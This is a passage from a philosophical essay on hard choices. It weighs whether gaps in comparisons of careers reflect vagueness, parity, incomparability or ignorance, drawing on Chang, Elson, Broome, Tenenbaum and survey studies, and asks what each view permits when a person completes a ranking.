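This reply doesn't cover every incomplete standard. "Ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6" is precise and incomplete, and it settles many mixed comparisons, but the ends of its range are implausibly sharp. An incomparabilist can make the ends vague, but then needs both vagueness at the edges of a gap and incomparability in the middle. Elson's argument shows only that this combination is less economical than vagueness alone, not that it is impossible.

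If vagueness explains gaps equally well, its economy is a good reason to prefer it. Elson accepts some awkward results, such as having to group Alf and Beth with Sartre's student, although we know that Beth isn't the better philosopher. He also admits that his view has no decisive advantage in explaining how a series of permissible choices can end badly, the problem Broome later claimed to solve. His opponents could still meet the burden by finding a difference between gaps and ordinary borderline cases. Chang thinks she has found one, because a coin toss can settle whether to count a borderline man as bald but not which of two careers is better.

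## Whether hard comparisons behave like borderline cases

Chang tests the vagueness reading with a sorting game. Jack has to put people into two piles, "bald" and "not bald". He knows everything relevant about their hair, he isn't in a hurry, and nobody gains or loses by where he puts anyone. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, Chang thinks she and Jack have no real disagreement, because they have drawn an arbitrary line in different places.

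Jack then has to decide whether the pair Mozart and Michelangelo belongs under "more creative" or "not more creative". Suppose he chooses the first pile and Jill the second. Chang thinks this disagreement is genuine. Jack and Jill can give arguments for their answers, and a coin toss wouldn't settle which of them is right. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, calls what is left over "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question of how two things compare stays open after someone has arbitrarily stipulated an answer. Her argument has three steps:

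1. Arbitrary stipulation can settle any borderline case, with no remainder.
2. Stipulating that one of two careers is better leaves a remainder.
3. So the two careers are not a borderline case of "better".

Chang also gives a simpler argument, based on our intuitions about the cases. If we are at all willing to call Herbert bald, we are also willing to call him not bald. But the appointments committee is inclined to say that Aye is not more talented than Bea, and is not similarly inclined to say that Aye is more talented.

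Herbert is a poor comparison because "bald" describes one man, while "more talented" relates two people. In Elson's closer example, Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, but they are spread thinly over his whole head, while Henry's thicker hairs form a ring. Asked which man is balder, we might well say "neither", as the committee does, and this looks like ordinary vagueness about how to weigh number against distribution. But Chang is open to parity outside value, and suggests that a bicycle and a length of timber may be on a par in bulkiness. Our intuitions about these cases are therefore weak evidence, and more depends on the argument about stipulation.

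### What a stipulation settles

One reply is that arbitrary stipulation looks wrong whenever something important depends on a vague word. If a law conscripted men of military age and a man of 57 were a borderline case, nobody would accept a coin toss to decide whether he had to serve. Lawyers would argue about the purpose of the law and the demands of the work. Chang noted in 2002 that if people's taxes depended on whether they were bald, there would be substantive arguments about who counted as bald. Elson quotes Constantinescu's suggestion that applying a vague word can seem less arbitrary simply because the outcome matters more to us. The choice of a career matters a great deal, so we should expect the same reluctance to settle it by stipulation.

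Chang answers that such considerations come from outside the comparison. An argument about a baldness tax would be about fairness or revenue, not about how much hair someone has. She also thinks the remainder appears even when nothing is at stake. If a teacher stipulated that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, this wouldn't settle how beautiful the paintings are, even if nobody cared. Elson agrees that importance can't be the whole explanation, since the rules of the sorting game exclude it. J. Robert Williams, another defender of indeterminacy, attributes our unease to knowing that equally good judges might stipulate differently. Chang replies that the remainder is not a feeling, because the question would stay just as open if a perfectly confident person stipulated an answer.

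A better reply is that stipulation leaves the original question unanswered for Herbert as well as for the careers. Chang accepts that the coin toss doesn't tell us whether Herbert is bald, because that is unsettled. Jack has in effect replaced "bald" with a more precise word and applied that. In the ordinary sense, Herbert is as much a borderline case as he was before. The difference between the cases is that we are happy to change words for Herbert but not for the careers.

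Chang similarly says it would be inappropriate to replace "morally better" with an invented "schmorally better". But we would resist the change even if "morally better" were vague, because we use "better" to decide what to do. A person who wants the better career has no reason to care which career is better in an invented sense.

Some defenders of vagueness might add that value words are always open to argument, or "essentially contested", as the philosopher W. B. Gallie put it. Chang replies that these defenders would then need a new account of vagueness. She also thinks that if sharpening a word can't resolve a gap, vagueness doesn't help explain it. But even if nobody has the authority to choose a sharpening, vagueness can still explain why gaps persist through small improvements and why they usually occur when each option is better in some respect.

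Elson raises a different difficulty. If Jack and Jill know everything relevant and agree that Mozart and Michelangelo form a gap, they agree that we can't truly say Mozart is more creative, so it is unclear what they could be arguing about. Anyone who has good reasons, based purely on creativity, for putting the pair in the "more creative" pile should think that Mozart is more creative.

Chang can answer that one of them is mistaken. If the two artists are on a par, Mozart is not more creative, so Jill, not Jack, has sorted the pair correctly. In her later work, Chang explains the remainder by arguing that stipulating that one option is better can't settle the matter if the two are in fact on a par.

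Her rivals can give the same explanation, however. If the artists are incomparable, it is just as false that Mozart is more creative. If Mozart is slightly more creative but nobody can tell, a coin toss won't reveal that fact. So even if the argument from stipulation succeeded, it would only count against vagueness, and wouldn't support parity over incomparability or ignorance.

Elson also offers a fairer test than Herbert, with two cases that are more alike. Jess and John have one university place left and two candidates. One scored about 5 per cent better on tests, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In the first version, Jess and John are told to admit the best candidates, which gives them a hard comparison. In the second, they must admit the candidate with the higher scores unless that person has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, and the difference in hours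 is a borderline case of "substantial". Elson thinks an arbitrary choice is permissible in both versions, and perhaps unavoidable.

That seems right about whom to admit. But Jess and John could toss a coin for the place and still disagree about which candidate was better. The example therefore shows that we should distinguish settling a choice from settling a comparison, but not that there is no remainder.

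Finally, Chang denies that choosing among the admissible weights on pay and interest is arbitrary, even though the weights look like sharpenings. In her view, people who disagree about whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy are having a real argument, and people who weigh the elements of justice differently disagree about justice itself and not only about the word. She accepts, though, that it may be only a question of words whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity, or whether access to natural beauty counts towards the goodness of a career.

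Argument can narrow a range of weights. Two people might start by accepting any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6 and persuade each other that only 0.45 to 0.55 is defensible. Careers A and B, which tie at 0.5, would still form a gap. If further argument would pick out a single weight, the gap was due to ignorance. If it would not, Chang needs to say what reasons could still favour one of the remaining weights over another. The vagueness reading is about the weights that good argument leaves open, and disagreement about those is much less obviously substantive.

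### Undecided words, hidden facts and unsettled values

Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, and Chang's argument affects their theories differently.

| Theory of vagueness | What a gap between two careers is | Is there one correct complete ordering? | What a stipulation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Our use of "better" has not fixed a single meaning | No, each sharpening gives its own | Changes the meaning of the word |
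| Epistemic | One ordinary relation holds, but nobody can know which | Yes | Guesses at a hidden fact |
| Metaphysical | The values of the careers are themselves unsettled | It is unsettled which ordering is correct | Leaves the values unsettled |

The semantic theory is the most open to objection, because someone torn between investment banking and interior design does not seem to be wondering what to call the two careers. As Chang says, they want to know how the careers compare, and they couldn't learn that by deciding how to use words.

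On the metaphysical theory, the vagueness is in the world. It may be unsettled whether a water droplet at the edge of a cloud is part of the cloud, however precisely we speak. One version holds that there are several fully precise ways the world might be, and that it is unsettled which of them is actual. The banking career is better in only some of them. Miriam Schoenfield argued in "Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness" (2015) that moral vagueness must be in the world if robust moral realism is true, roughly the view that moral facts don't depend on what we think or say.

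Chang thinks stipulation works here too, because we can arbitrarily treat one of the precise worlds as actual. She cites Williams's remark that we resolve such cases by judging "randomly and groundlessly". But a groundless judgement that the droplet belongs to the cloud doesn't make it part of the cloud, just as a groundless judgement about two careers doesn't change their value. The metaphysical theory therefore predicts the remainder that Chang describes. Its main drawback is that it relies on the idea that the world itself can be vague, which many philosophers reject.

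If vague words have exact but unknowable boundaries, as epistemicists hold, then one weight on pay is correct for the scored careers. If that weight were 0.52, A would be better than B by 6.08 to 5.92. *Parity versus Ignorance* describes epistemicists as holding that we are irresolvably ignorant of how the options compare, whereas more research might resolve ordinary ignorance. Epistemicists reject the first step of Chang's argument because, on their view, a coin toss doesn't settle whether Herbert is bald either. Chang grants that baldness might have a precise boundary, but she finds it much harder to believe that for every pair of very different careers there is an exact truth about whether another dollar would make one of them better.

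Epistemicism does not by itself guarantee a complete ordering. Sharp but hidden lines might separate the legal careers that are better than the philosopher's, those that are incomparable with it, and those that are worse. Epistemicists have two arguments against this possibility.

The first argument concerns equality. On this picture, we could know that no career between the hidden lines can be exactly as good as the philosopher's, just as no colour in a hard stretch can be exactly as red as Broome's orange. Yet well-informed people who hesitate between two careers usually can't be certain that the careers aren't exactly equal. An incomparabilist can answer that the small-improvement argument gives them a reason to rule out equality, so the argument from equality is inconclusive.

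The second argument is also directed at parity. A good career is presumably better than one that isn't good. If vague words have sharp boundaries, there is an exact line between good careers and the rest. If a lawyer's career falls just above that line and a clarinettist's just below it, the lawyer's is better, although nobody could know this and the pair looks like an ordinary gap. Chang would call these careers on a par, and she would be wrong. The argument needs only the principle about good careers and a sharp boundary for "good career", so it doesn't have to assume that gaps are cases of vagueness.

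The argument does not establish that epistemicism rules out parity, although some epistemicists draw that conclusion. Two careers well above the line might still be on a par. If the clarinettist's career improved enough to cross the line, a defender of parity could say that it had gone from worse than the lawyer's to on a par with it.

Still, "fairly good", "very good" and "excellent" would have hidden boundaries too, and two careers on opposite sides of any such boundary could not be on a par. Whether two careers were on a par would then depend on boundaries that seem to have nothing to do with how they compare. A defender of parity could instead deny that good things are always better than things that aren't good. Gustafsson has defended a theory in population ethics on which some lives are neither good, bad nor neutral, and a good life need not be better than one of these. The denial is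 harder to accept for careers, so epistemicism and parity, though consistent, are awkward to hold together.

### When it is unclear whether a comparison is hard

Gaps have unclear edges. Adding 0.9 to both of A's scores gives a new career that scores (8.9, 4.9). It beats B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but at 0.38 it scores 6.42 and B scores 6.48. If it is unclear whether 0.38 is an admissible weight, it is also unclear whether the new career is better than B or forms a gap with it.

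On the semantic theory, "admissible" is vague and has sharpenings of its own. The same question then arises about those sharpenings, and critics argue that the theory will need a sharp line somewhere. Some philosophers avoid this regress by denying that there are borderline cases of being borderline. The metaphysical theory faces the same problem, since it can be unsettled whether the value of a career is unsettled. Epistemicists have the simplest account, since we can be ignorant of where our ignorance ends, but they have already accepted the sharp boundaries that other theorists try to avoid.

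Defenders of parity and incomparability have to explain what kind of line separates "better" from parity or incomparability. A sharp line that careful people could locate is implausible, because we hesitate at the edges of a gap too. If the line is sharp but hidden, it is unclear why we shouldn't explain the original gap by a hidden line as well. Adding a relation of "super-parity" between "better" and "on a par" would only create more lines to explain.

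The natural answer is that "on a par" and "incomparable" are themselves vague. In reply to Elson, Chang says that "comparable" could be vague only if at least one of her four relations was vague, which leaves room for borderline cases of parity. (Broome's collapsing principle would exclude such cases, but he no longer claims that it is always true.)

This answer is a problem for the argument from stipulation. If the career scoring (8.9, 4.9) is a borderline case between "better than B" and "on a par with B", the first step of that argument implies that a coin toss can settle it with no remainder. But tossing the coin would still mean stipulating whether one career is better than another, which Chang says we can't do for A and B.

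She might accept that a coin toss can settle cases at the edge. She thinks vagueness is most plausible where we draw a line through a series of similar things, as when someone adds perfume to excrement one drop at a time until it no longer smells disgusting. A coin could then settle at one salary, but not at a slightly lower one, whether a legal career was better than the philosopher's. It is hard to see why such a small difference in salary should matter in that way. If a coin toss leaves something open at the edge too, borderline cases can have a remainder, and the argument against vagueness fails.

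### What people say when asked

Most of this debate relies on philosophers' own reactions, but Messerli and Reuter (2017) surveyed people recruited online for *Hard Cases of Comparison*. One group of 99 compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 42 said that law was neither better nor worse. When the legal career came with two extra holidays, 33 of the 42 still said "neither".

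Another 97 people compared careers at two similar law firms. At first 92 said "neither", but only 9 of them still did when one firm offered the holidays. A second pair of surveys, which used a one-dollar bonus, had similar results. Of those who first said "neither" about going out with friends and doing sport, 60 per cent said it again when one option came with the dollar. Of those who first said "neither" about two fitness clubs, 77 per cent switched to the club with the dollar.

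People without philosophical training therefore distinguish gaps from ties. The surveys don't show whether gaps are vague, because they offered only three answers: better, worse, and neither better nor worse. People who thought the comparison was unsettled would probably have chosen "neither", and so would people who thought the options were on a par. Not everyone accepted the whole small-improvement argument. Of the 33 who said "neither" twice about law and art, 20 then said that the legal career was better with the holidays than without them. Most of the rest of the 99 had preferred one of the careers from the start, so the comparison was not a gap for them.

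In a third survey, Messerli and Reuter tried to test incomparability. They asked 71 people who had called law and architecture "neither better nor worse" how many extra holidays would make them choose one of the two. The average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be choosing the holidays rather than the career, so those who valued holidays more should need fewer. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people valued holidays and how many they needed, and concluded that people treat the careers as roughly comparable.

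This is only weak evidence against incomparability. An incomparabilist who uses a partial order already accepts that a large enough improvement can make one career better. On all three readings, the more someone values holidays, the fewer it should take to close a gap of a given size. The missing correlation is therefore equally puzzling for all three, unless people who value holidays more also have wider gaps.

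A second paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli, 2017), asked 151 people to name a pair of drinks, events or university courses where they couldn't say that either was better. The participants then imagined a 5 per cent discount on one of the pair. The table shows how many still said "neither", and how many of those thought the discounted option better than the same option at full price.

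| Choice | Still said "neither" after the discount | Of these, preferred the discounted option to the same one at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 38% | 6 of 21 |
| Events | 37% | 3 of 14 |
| Courses | 51% | 17 of 29 |

Denying that a discount improves a drink is odd. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only whether the discounted drink was better, between 85 and 91 per cent in each group said it was. People who denied this after answering "neither" twice may have been trying to stay consistent, or may have thought the discount too small to mention. Either way, the order of the questions affects how much support the small-improvement argument gets.

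Reuter and Messerli also found that most people think it appropriate to use a random procedure, such as tossing a coin, in a hard choice. The proportion was no different for choices between equally good options. This is evidence against the claim that people ordinarily reject coin tosses for hard choices, though it can't show that they are right to accept them. It doesn't refute Chang's argument about remainder either, because a person can toss a coin to decide what to do and still wonder which option was better, as in Elson's admissions game.

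### One reading for every gap?

The readings are rival accounts of particular pairs, so a reading may be right about one pair and wrong about another. Andersson argues that in some hard cases one of the three ordinary relations definitely holds, and that in others it is vague which one does, but that none are cases of incomparability or parity. Chang restricts her claim to comparisons between things that differ in kind, and allows that ignorance and vagueness also occur.

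Broome claims that all gaps in betterness are due to vagueness. Chang objects that his arguments rely on series in which each career is slightly better than the last. She says we can't always construct such a series, because a rise in salary can bring in a new kind of value. She needs only one suitable series to show that parity exists, whereas Broome's argument must cover every gap. His case for vagueness could therefore succeed for legal careers that differ only in salary and still leave other gaps unexplained.

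Ignorance fits gaps that more information would close, including very close contests. The contest between Aye and Bea might be one of these. The semantic theory fits cases where we haven't decided what a word covers, such as whether natural beauty counts towards the goodness of a career. Incomparability is most plausible where there is no acceptable way to trade one consideration against another, and so no weights to hesitate between. Some economists think this is true of the well-being of different people.

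The best examples of parity are matters of taste. Someone who has just tried the sorbet and the pie has little left to learn about how they taste, and may be sure that the two are comparable and that neither is tastier. Vagueness fits better where people trade considerations against each other at a rough rate, such as a job's pay and how interesting it is, and where small improvements gradually bring one option closer to being better. The metaphysical theory of vagueness is the more natural one for those who think such comparisons concern more than our use of words.

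A single choice can also contain more than one kind of gap. Sartre's pupil did not know whether he would reach the fighting. Finding out might have settled what he should do, or left a narrower gap that no further information could close.

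## What each reading permits when a gap is filled

Suppose someone's settled comparisons don't rank career A, which scores (8, 4) on pay and interest, against career B, which scores (4, 8). They have to produce a complete ranking, so they put A above B. Is that ranking true of the careers' values? Is it the only right way to complete the ordering? If not, may they choose it arbitrarily, as by flipping a coin? The answers depend on whether the gap was a case of incomparability, parity or vagueness.

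| What the gap is | Is "A is better than B" true? | Is one completion uniquely right? | May a person pick a completion arbitrarily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, including epistemicism | True or false, but we don't know which | Yes | Only when the evidence is evenly balanced |
| Semantic vagueness | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | No, each sharpening gives its own | Yes, from among the sharpenings |
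| Metaphysical vagueness | Unsettled | It is unsettled which one is right | Yes, in order to act |
| Incomparability | False | No, all of them are false | Yes, as a way of choosing but not as a claim about value |
| Parity (Chang) | False, unless a commitment makes it true for that person | No | No, the person should commit or drift |
| Parity (Rabinowicz) | False, though a person may prefer A | No | Yes, from among the permissible orderings |

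The first row assumes trichotomy. An epistemicist who thinks that sharp but hidden lines enclose a zone of incomparable careers should use the incomparability row for careers inside that zone.

### Estimating a hidden fact

If the gap is due to ignorance, filling it means making an estimate. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, and concludes that a coin toss is permissible. But a coin toss is permissible only when nothing favours either box. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) describes a doctor with a drug that will save one of two patients and give the other no benefit. Because of hackers, the doctor can't look up which patient is which, and can only pick one and hope. But if an old chart suggested that one patient was likelier to benefit, tossing a coin would be negligent.

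The same goes for the careers. Suppose a person thinks the correct weight on pay is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and spreads their confidence evenly over that range. Averaged over those weights, A and B are each worth 6, so a coin toss between them is reasonable. But A+, which scores (8.2, 4.2), averages 6.2, so the person's best estimate puts it above B. When the gap is due to ignorance, a small improvement can therefore decide which option to choose, even though the person still isn't prepared to say which is better.

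The estimate depends on how the person spreads their confidence. If they instead spread it evenly over the ratio of the weight on interest to the weight on pay, from two thirds to one and a half, the average weight on pay is about 0.487, and B beats A by 6.05 to 5.95. Averaging is a disputed way to handle uncertainty about values. Still, a person who fills the gap by estimation has a claim about the ranking to defend, and new evidence can show that they should change it.

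### Stipulating a sharper meaning

On the semantic theory of vagueness, a person who adopts a weight of 0.55 gives "better career" a more precise meaning, on which A is better than B. The ranking is true in this new sense, though it remains unsettled in the ordinary one. Similarly, legislators who set the age of adulthood at eighteen choose a reasonable line, where nineteen might also have been reasonable, rather than discover when childhood ends. Such a stipulation is misleading only if someone presents it as a discovery.

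On the metaphysical theory, adopting a weight of 0.55 only sets a policy for choosing, and it remains unsettled whether the resulting completion is correct.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Elson argues that a person may choose a career on the basis of one sharpening. Suppose it is indeterminate whether A or B is best, but definite that no other option is. Choosing any other option is then definitely not the best thing to do. If the person chooses A or B, it is indeterminate whether they have done the best thing, and there is no particular option that they definitely ought to have taken instead.

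Elson uses the analogy of walking past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and having to say whether each is tall. You have to switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere, and nobody can fault you for switching at one borderline man rather than another.

Elson calls such choices "acceptable" rather than "permissible" because Susanna Rinard defended the stricter view in 2015 that it is indeterminate whether each choice is permissible. Broome's treatment of Sartre's student also makes permissibility depend on the sharpening. The dispute makes little difference to someone who has to choose between A and B, because on the stricter view neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely wrong.

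However, one of Elson's two reasons can hold without the other. Suppose a third career, M, scores (5.9, 5.9), so it is worth 5.9 at every weight. A beats M when the weight on pay is above 0.475, and B beats M when it is below 0.525. Neither is definitely better than M, so M forms a gap with each of them. But the better of A and B is worth at least 6 at every weight, so M is definitely not the best of the three.

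If someone takes M, a critic can truly say that they didn't take the best career, but can't name the one they should have taken. Elson's first reason counts against M, but his second doesn't. He would follow the first and reject M, because he requires an acceptable option to be best on at least one sharpening.

By contrast, an incomparabilist who requires only a maximal option allows a person to choose M, because no available career is better. Vagueness and incomparability therefore permit different choices, even among three careers with fixed scores.

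Defending M on the grounds that a balanced career is valuable makes balance a third criterion, which the scores leave out. If the scores are complete, M's only distinction is that neither A nor B beats it at every weight. Whether someone thinks this is enough to justify choosing M is a good test of how far they are willing to rely on maximality.

### Two kinds of incompleteness

An incomparabilist can accept either choice between A and B, but not a ranking meant to describe how the two compare in value, even one that treats them as equal.

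Sen's 1997 paper on maximisation distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when a person hasn't yet ranked two options but might do so with more information or thought, and assertive when the person judges that the two can't be ranked. Suppose two friends both decline to rank law against playing the clarinet. One has never spoken to a working clarinettist, while the other has done both jobs for years and is convinced that they don't compare. If we ask each for a complete ranking, the first can guess and correct the guess later. The second can tell us which job they would take, but would contradict their own view by calling it the better one.

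A list of settled comparisons doesn't show whether its incompleteness is tentative or assertive, since both kinds leave the same pairs unranked. Choices may not show it either, because the maximal options are the same in both cases. Sen treats Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks, as unable to rank them. Both haystacks were maximal and starving wasn't, so the donkey should have eaten one whichever kind of incompleteness it had.

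A gap due to ignorance is normally tentative, meaning that more information or thought could close it, although epistemicists think that no amount of thought will close some gaps. A gap due to incomparability or parity is assertive, meaning that the options can't be ranked. Vagueness fits neither description well. More information won't supply the missing comparison, but a defender of vagueness doesn't say that the careers can't be ranked, because every way of making "better" precise ranks them.

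### Commitment, drifting and the coin

If A and B are on a par, it is again false that A is better. Chang nevertheless thinks that parity calls for a special response. In *Human in the Loop!* Chang claims that it is never "intrinsically" permissible to toss a coin between options on a par, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other. An extrinsic consideration, such as saving time, might still permit it. Under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, by contrast, she holds that a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible. (For incomparable options this is a thin sort of permission, because she also holds that practical reason doesn't apply to them.)

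When options are on a par, Chang thinks we should either commit or drift. *Hard Choices* explains the difference by distinguishing two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside our will, such as the financial security of a legal career, while will-based reasons come from the will. When the given reasons for careers in law and philosophy are on a par, a person can put their will behind a feature of one, such as the security of law, and so create a new reason to choose it. They may then have most reason, all told, to become a lawyer. Someone else in the same position might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and so have most reason to become a philosopher.

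Chang separates commitments from promises. A promise depends on another person's response, and it gives us a reason because of a general principle about keeping promises. A commitment needs nobody else and is itself the source of the reason. It also doesn't bind us in the future. Someone who commits to building a life with George can stop a moment later, although they may owe alimony if they have married him by then. We can't commit to just anything, because will-based reasons come into play only within limits set by the given ones. For example, we can't create a sufficient reason to murder someone by willing it.

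To drift is to choose an option because of something in its favour, without putting one's will behind it. A person might drift into law because it is safe or will please their parents. Chang regards drifting as rational, since it doesn't go against the given reasons.

If A and B are on a par, the claim that A is better than B is false before a person commits to A. Afterwards the person may have most reason to choose A, and Chang is willing to suppose that the commitment has made A better. The ranking is then true, but only for that person and only while the commitment lasts. A single commitment may not complete the ordering. Chang accepts that given and will-based reasons, taken together, may again be on a par, in which case the person can make a further commitment.

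It is hard to see why drifting should be permissible if tossing a coin isn't. A person who drifts into law for the security doesn't think that security outweighs the intellectual excitement of philosophy. Another person might toss a coin, get law, and take the job for its security. Both have a reason to be a lawyer, but neither has a reason to choose law over philosophy.

Chang's case for these distinctions relies partly on matching each value relation with its own response. We choose the better option, pick between equals, plump between incomparables, and commit or drift between options on a par. But this matching doesn't show that picking is wrong when options are on a par.

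Rabinowicz's version of parity implies the opposite. Either preference is permissible when A and B are on a par, so a person may adopt one without a new reason and act on it. His model doesn't forbid using a coin to decide which. But permissible preferences can't always be combined. A weight below 0.475 supports preferring M to A, and a weight above 0.525 supports preferring M to B, but no weight supports both. If the weights are the only source of permissible orderings, nobody may rank M first.

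Costella (2024), in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, takes a position between these two, arguing that we may settle a hard choice by picking but not by plumping. On this view, some arbitrary choices are acceptable, but constraints of morality and agency limit how we may make them.

### Desserts and retirements

Chang defines hard choices by how the options relate, not by how much they matter, so choosing a dessert, a haircut or a toaster oven can be a hard choice, as *Hard Choices* acknowledges. Her rule then implies that the relation between sorbet and pie never makes it permissible to toss a coin for them, though most people would readily do so.

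She replies that low stakes and lack of time can be extrinsic grounds for settling a matter arbitrarily, and that a person can always drift, as when they accept whatever haircut the salon is offering.

But tossing a coin can seem reasonable even without practical pressures. A diner who has the whole evening free, would enjoy either dessert and doesn't mind thinking longer might still toss a coin. If this is a mistake, the low stakes explain why it's a small one, but she doesn't seem to have made a mistake at all. The desserts may well be on a par, so the example doesn't refute parity, but it casts doubt on the claim that parity rules out coin tosses.

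Elson's chapter offers a simpler explanation of when it makes sense to keep thinking. Suppose two bunches of bananas cost £1 each, and one is riper and less bruised while the other is bigger. It would be absurd to compare them with a notebook and a food scale, even though the bunches form a gap. But it's worth inspecting avocados closely, because they are more likely than bananas to be bad. Elson concludes that deliberation has benefits and drawbacks like any other activity, and that a gap doesn't automatically make it worthwhile. Choosing a career usually deserves more thought than choosing bananas because that thought may well improve the choice.

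Tenenbaum thinks this leaves something out. His example is Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on whether to take early retirement and has found, every time, that neither option was better. Now she faces the same decision. She doesn't think she is unusual, so she is practically certain that both options are permissible for her too. It would still be bizarre for her to choose one without thinking about what it would involve.

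He explains this by saying that choosing well requires choosing for reasons that justify the choice, which he calls the Kantian condition. In his example menu, the asparagus soup is both tasty and healthy, the cheese soufflé is tastier but unhealthy, and the raw broccoli is healthier but not tasty. Someone may choose the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but choosing it only because it is tasty would be a mistake, since the soufflé is tastier.

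In the same way, Mary might have good grounds for retiring to write a novel. But suppose she retires to be near her family in Minnesota while keeping enough money to live on, and she deleted, without reading them, emails saying that she could keep her job and work from there. Those grounds don't justify retiring, because keeping her job would have served them better. When Mary knows that retirement is permissible, she knows only that there is some good way of choosing it.

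The soup resembles M, which is middling on both criteria. Someone who chose M only for the pay would have done better with A. Tenenbaum would presumably let a person choose M for its combination of pay and interest, but the vagueness reading with fixed weights rules out M whatever the reason for choosing it.

This account explains our attitudes to coin tosses better than Chang's rule does. If Mary tosses a coin before thinking about either option, she has no worked-out grounds for whichever one comes up. Once she knows what she would do in retirement and what she would stay on for, and has checked that neither plan has an obvious flaw, it is much less clear that tossing a coin would be wrong. Suppose, similarly, that someone can save only one of two treasured things from a fire, a portrait of their grandmother or their son's yearbook. Tenenbaum thinks they needn't deliberate, even if we ignore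 the urgency, because the grounds for each option are already clear, although the choice matters a great deal.

Tenenbaum doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for the Kantian condition. He describes Jeri, who lets a planner choose Jeri's career and spouse. The planner reasons better than Jeri but explains very little. Something seems wrong with this life even if every choice is correct. We might reply that understanding one's own choices is just one good among many. Tenenbaum answers that other goods should then be able to make up for its absence, and he doubts that they can.

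Chang replies in *What's so Hard about Hard Choices?* (2024) that the difficulty Tenenbaum has found also arises in easy choices, since they too require us to specify our options and ends. She thinks the distinctive difficulty of hard choices is putting oneself behind an option. Her observation about easy choices seems right, because Mary could delete the wrong emails even if retirement were clearly better. But it may show only that hard choices are less special than Chang supposes. Andreou, in *Incommensurability and Hardness*, also rejects the idea that the structure of these choices makes them distinctively hard.

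### What does the work when reasons run out

Raz, Chang and Elson also disagree about what happens in a person who fills a gap. According to Elson's chapter, Raz contrasts two pictures of human action. On the rationalist picture, people normally do what they believe they have most reason to do. On the classical conception, which Raz prefers, reasons normally leave several eligible options and the will selects one. If five takeaway restaurants in Reading are better than all the others but incomparable with one another, reason rules out the others, and the person chooses one of the five without needing a reason to pick it over the other four or creating one by choosing it.

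Chang gives the will a larger role. In one argument, she notes that people keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good. This often seems rational, although it would be pointless between exact equals. She suggests that this further deliberation serves to create reasons.

Elson replies that people sensibly keep deliberating in ordinary cases too. He once found what looked like the best travel insurance, kept searching, and bought the policy he had found first. The extra search made him more confident that he wasn't wasting money. Vagueness can also make us hesitate. Most of us would take a while to find the shortest tall man in a crowded room, even though we would end up choosing arbitrarily among the borderline cases. These examples weaken Chang's argument from deliberation, but they don't show that we can't create reasons.

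Tenenbaum raises a deeper problem about how someone could deliberate over what to commit to. If the given reasons favoured becoming a tax accountant over a landscaper, accountancy would be the better career, and the two wouldn't be on a par. If created reasons favoured it, we could ask how the person had decided to create those reasons. Chang accepts that reasons don't guide commitment. But then the commitment is arbitrary, in the sense that the person doesn't make it because reasons favour it. Her theory moves the arbitrary step from the choice of a career to the choice of what to stand for, rather than removing it. That may be a better place for it, because the person then has a reason they can call their own.

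Elson's own view keeps the rationalist picture, without giving the will any special power, and adds that it is often indeterminate what we have most reason to do. He also explores the idea that all reasons come from desires, which would let people change their reasons by ordinary means. If it is indeterminate whether someone has most reason to do A or B, they may see one therapist to strengthen their desire for A or another to strengthen their desire for B. Unlike a commitment, trying to change a desire might not work, and it isn't always allowed. For example, a smoker who has most reason to quit shouldn't dwell on the horrors of withdrawal to weaken that reason.

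On all three readings, a person may choose A over B even if A was not definitely better beforehand. Inferring a ranking from people's choices therefore requires care, especially when the inference combines choices made on different occasions.

### Consistent but unfaithful

The two worse careers in the earlier example of an arbitrary completion are A−, which scores (7, 3), and B−, which scores (3, 7). Someone chooses A over B. Years later, when only A− and B− are on offer, they choose B−. Each choice is best under some admissible weights, and together they suggest the ranking A, B, B−, A−.

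The only gaps among the four careers are between A and B and between A− and B−. We can fill each in either direction, which gives four strict completions.

| Completion, best first | Weight needed to rank A and B this way | Weight needed to rank A− and B− this way | Does any single weight give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A−, B− | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Yes |
| B, A, B−, A− | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Yes |
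| A, B, B−, A− | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | No |
| B, A, A−, B− | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | No |

All four rankings keep every settled comparison, but each of the last two gives more weight to pay in one pair and more weight to interest in the other. The ranking A, B, B−, A− is therefore consistent but misrepresents the considerations it is supposed to reflect.

A person could defend the ranking by claiming that pay matters more among better careers. They would then have to argue that this new standard, in which the weight of pay varies, is admissible. Without that argument, the only reason to accept the ranking is that it is consistent.

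If the gaps are due to ignorance of the correct weight, this ranking is certainly false, whichever weight is correct. On the vagueness reading, the ranking as a whole is definitely false, although neither of the verdicts it adds is definitely false. Someone who fills the gaps by stipulation is therefore free only to choose one sharpening for the whole ranking. Tossing a separate coin for each gap gives an even chance of producing a ranking that is definitely false.

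An incomparabilist can't single it out in this way, because all four completions are equally false as claims about value. The incomparabilist can still call it a poor policy for someone who wants to treat pay and interest consistently, but that objection depends on the purpose of the ranking.

Chang's theory could even allow it. A person who commits to favoring pay would normally have a reason to take A over B and A− over B−. But commitments can lapse, so the same person might favor pay in one year and interest in another. Each verdict would then have matched their reasons at the time, although their reasons at any one time might never have supported the whole combined ranking.

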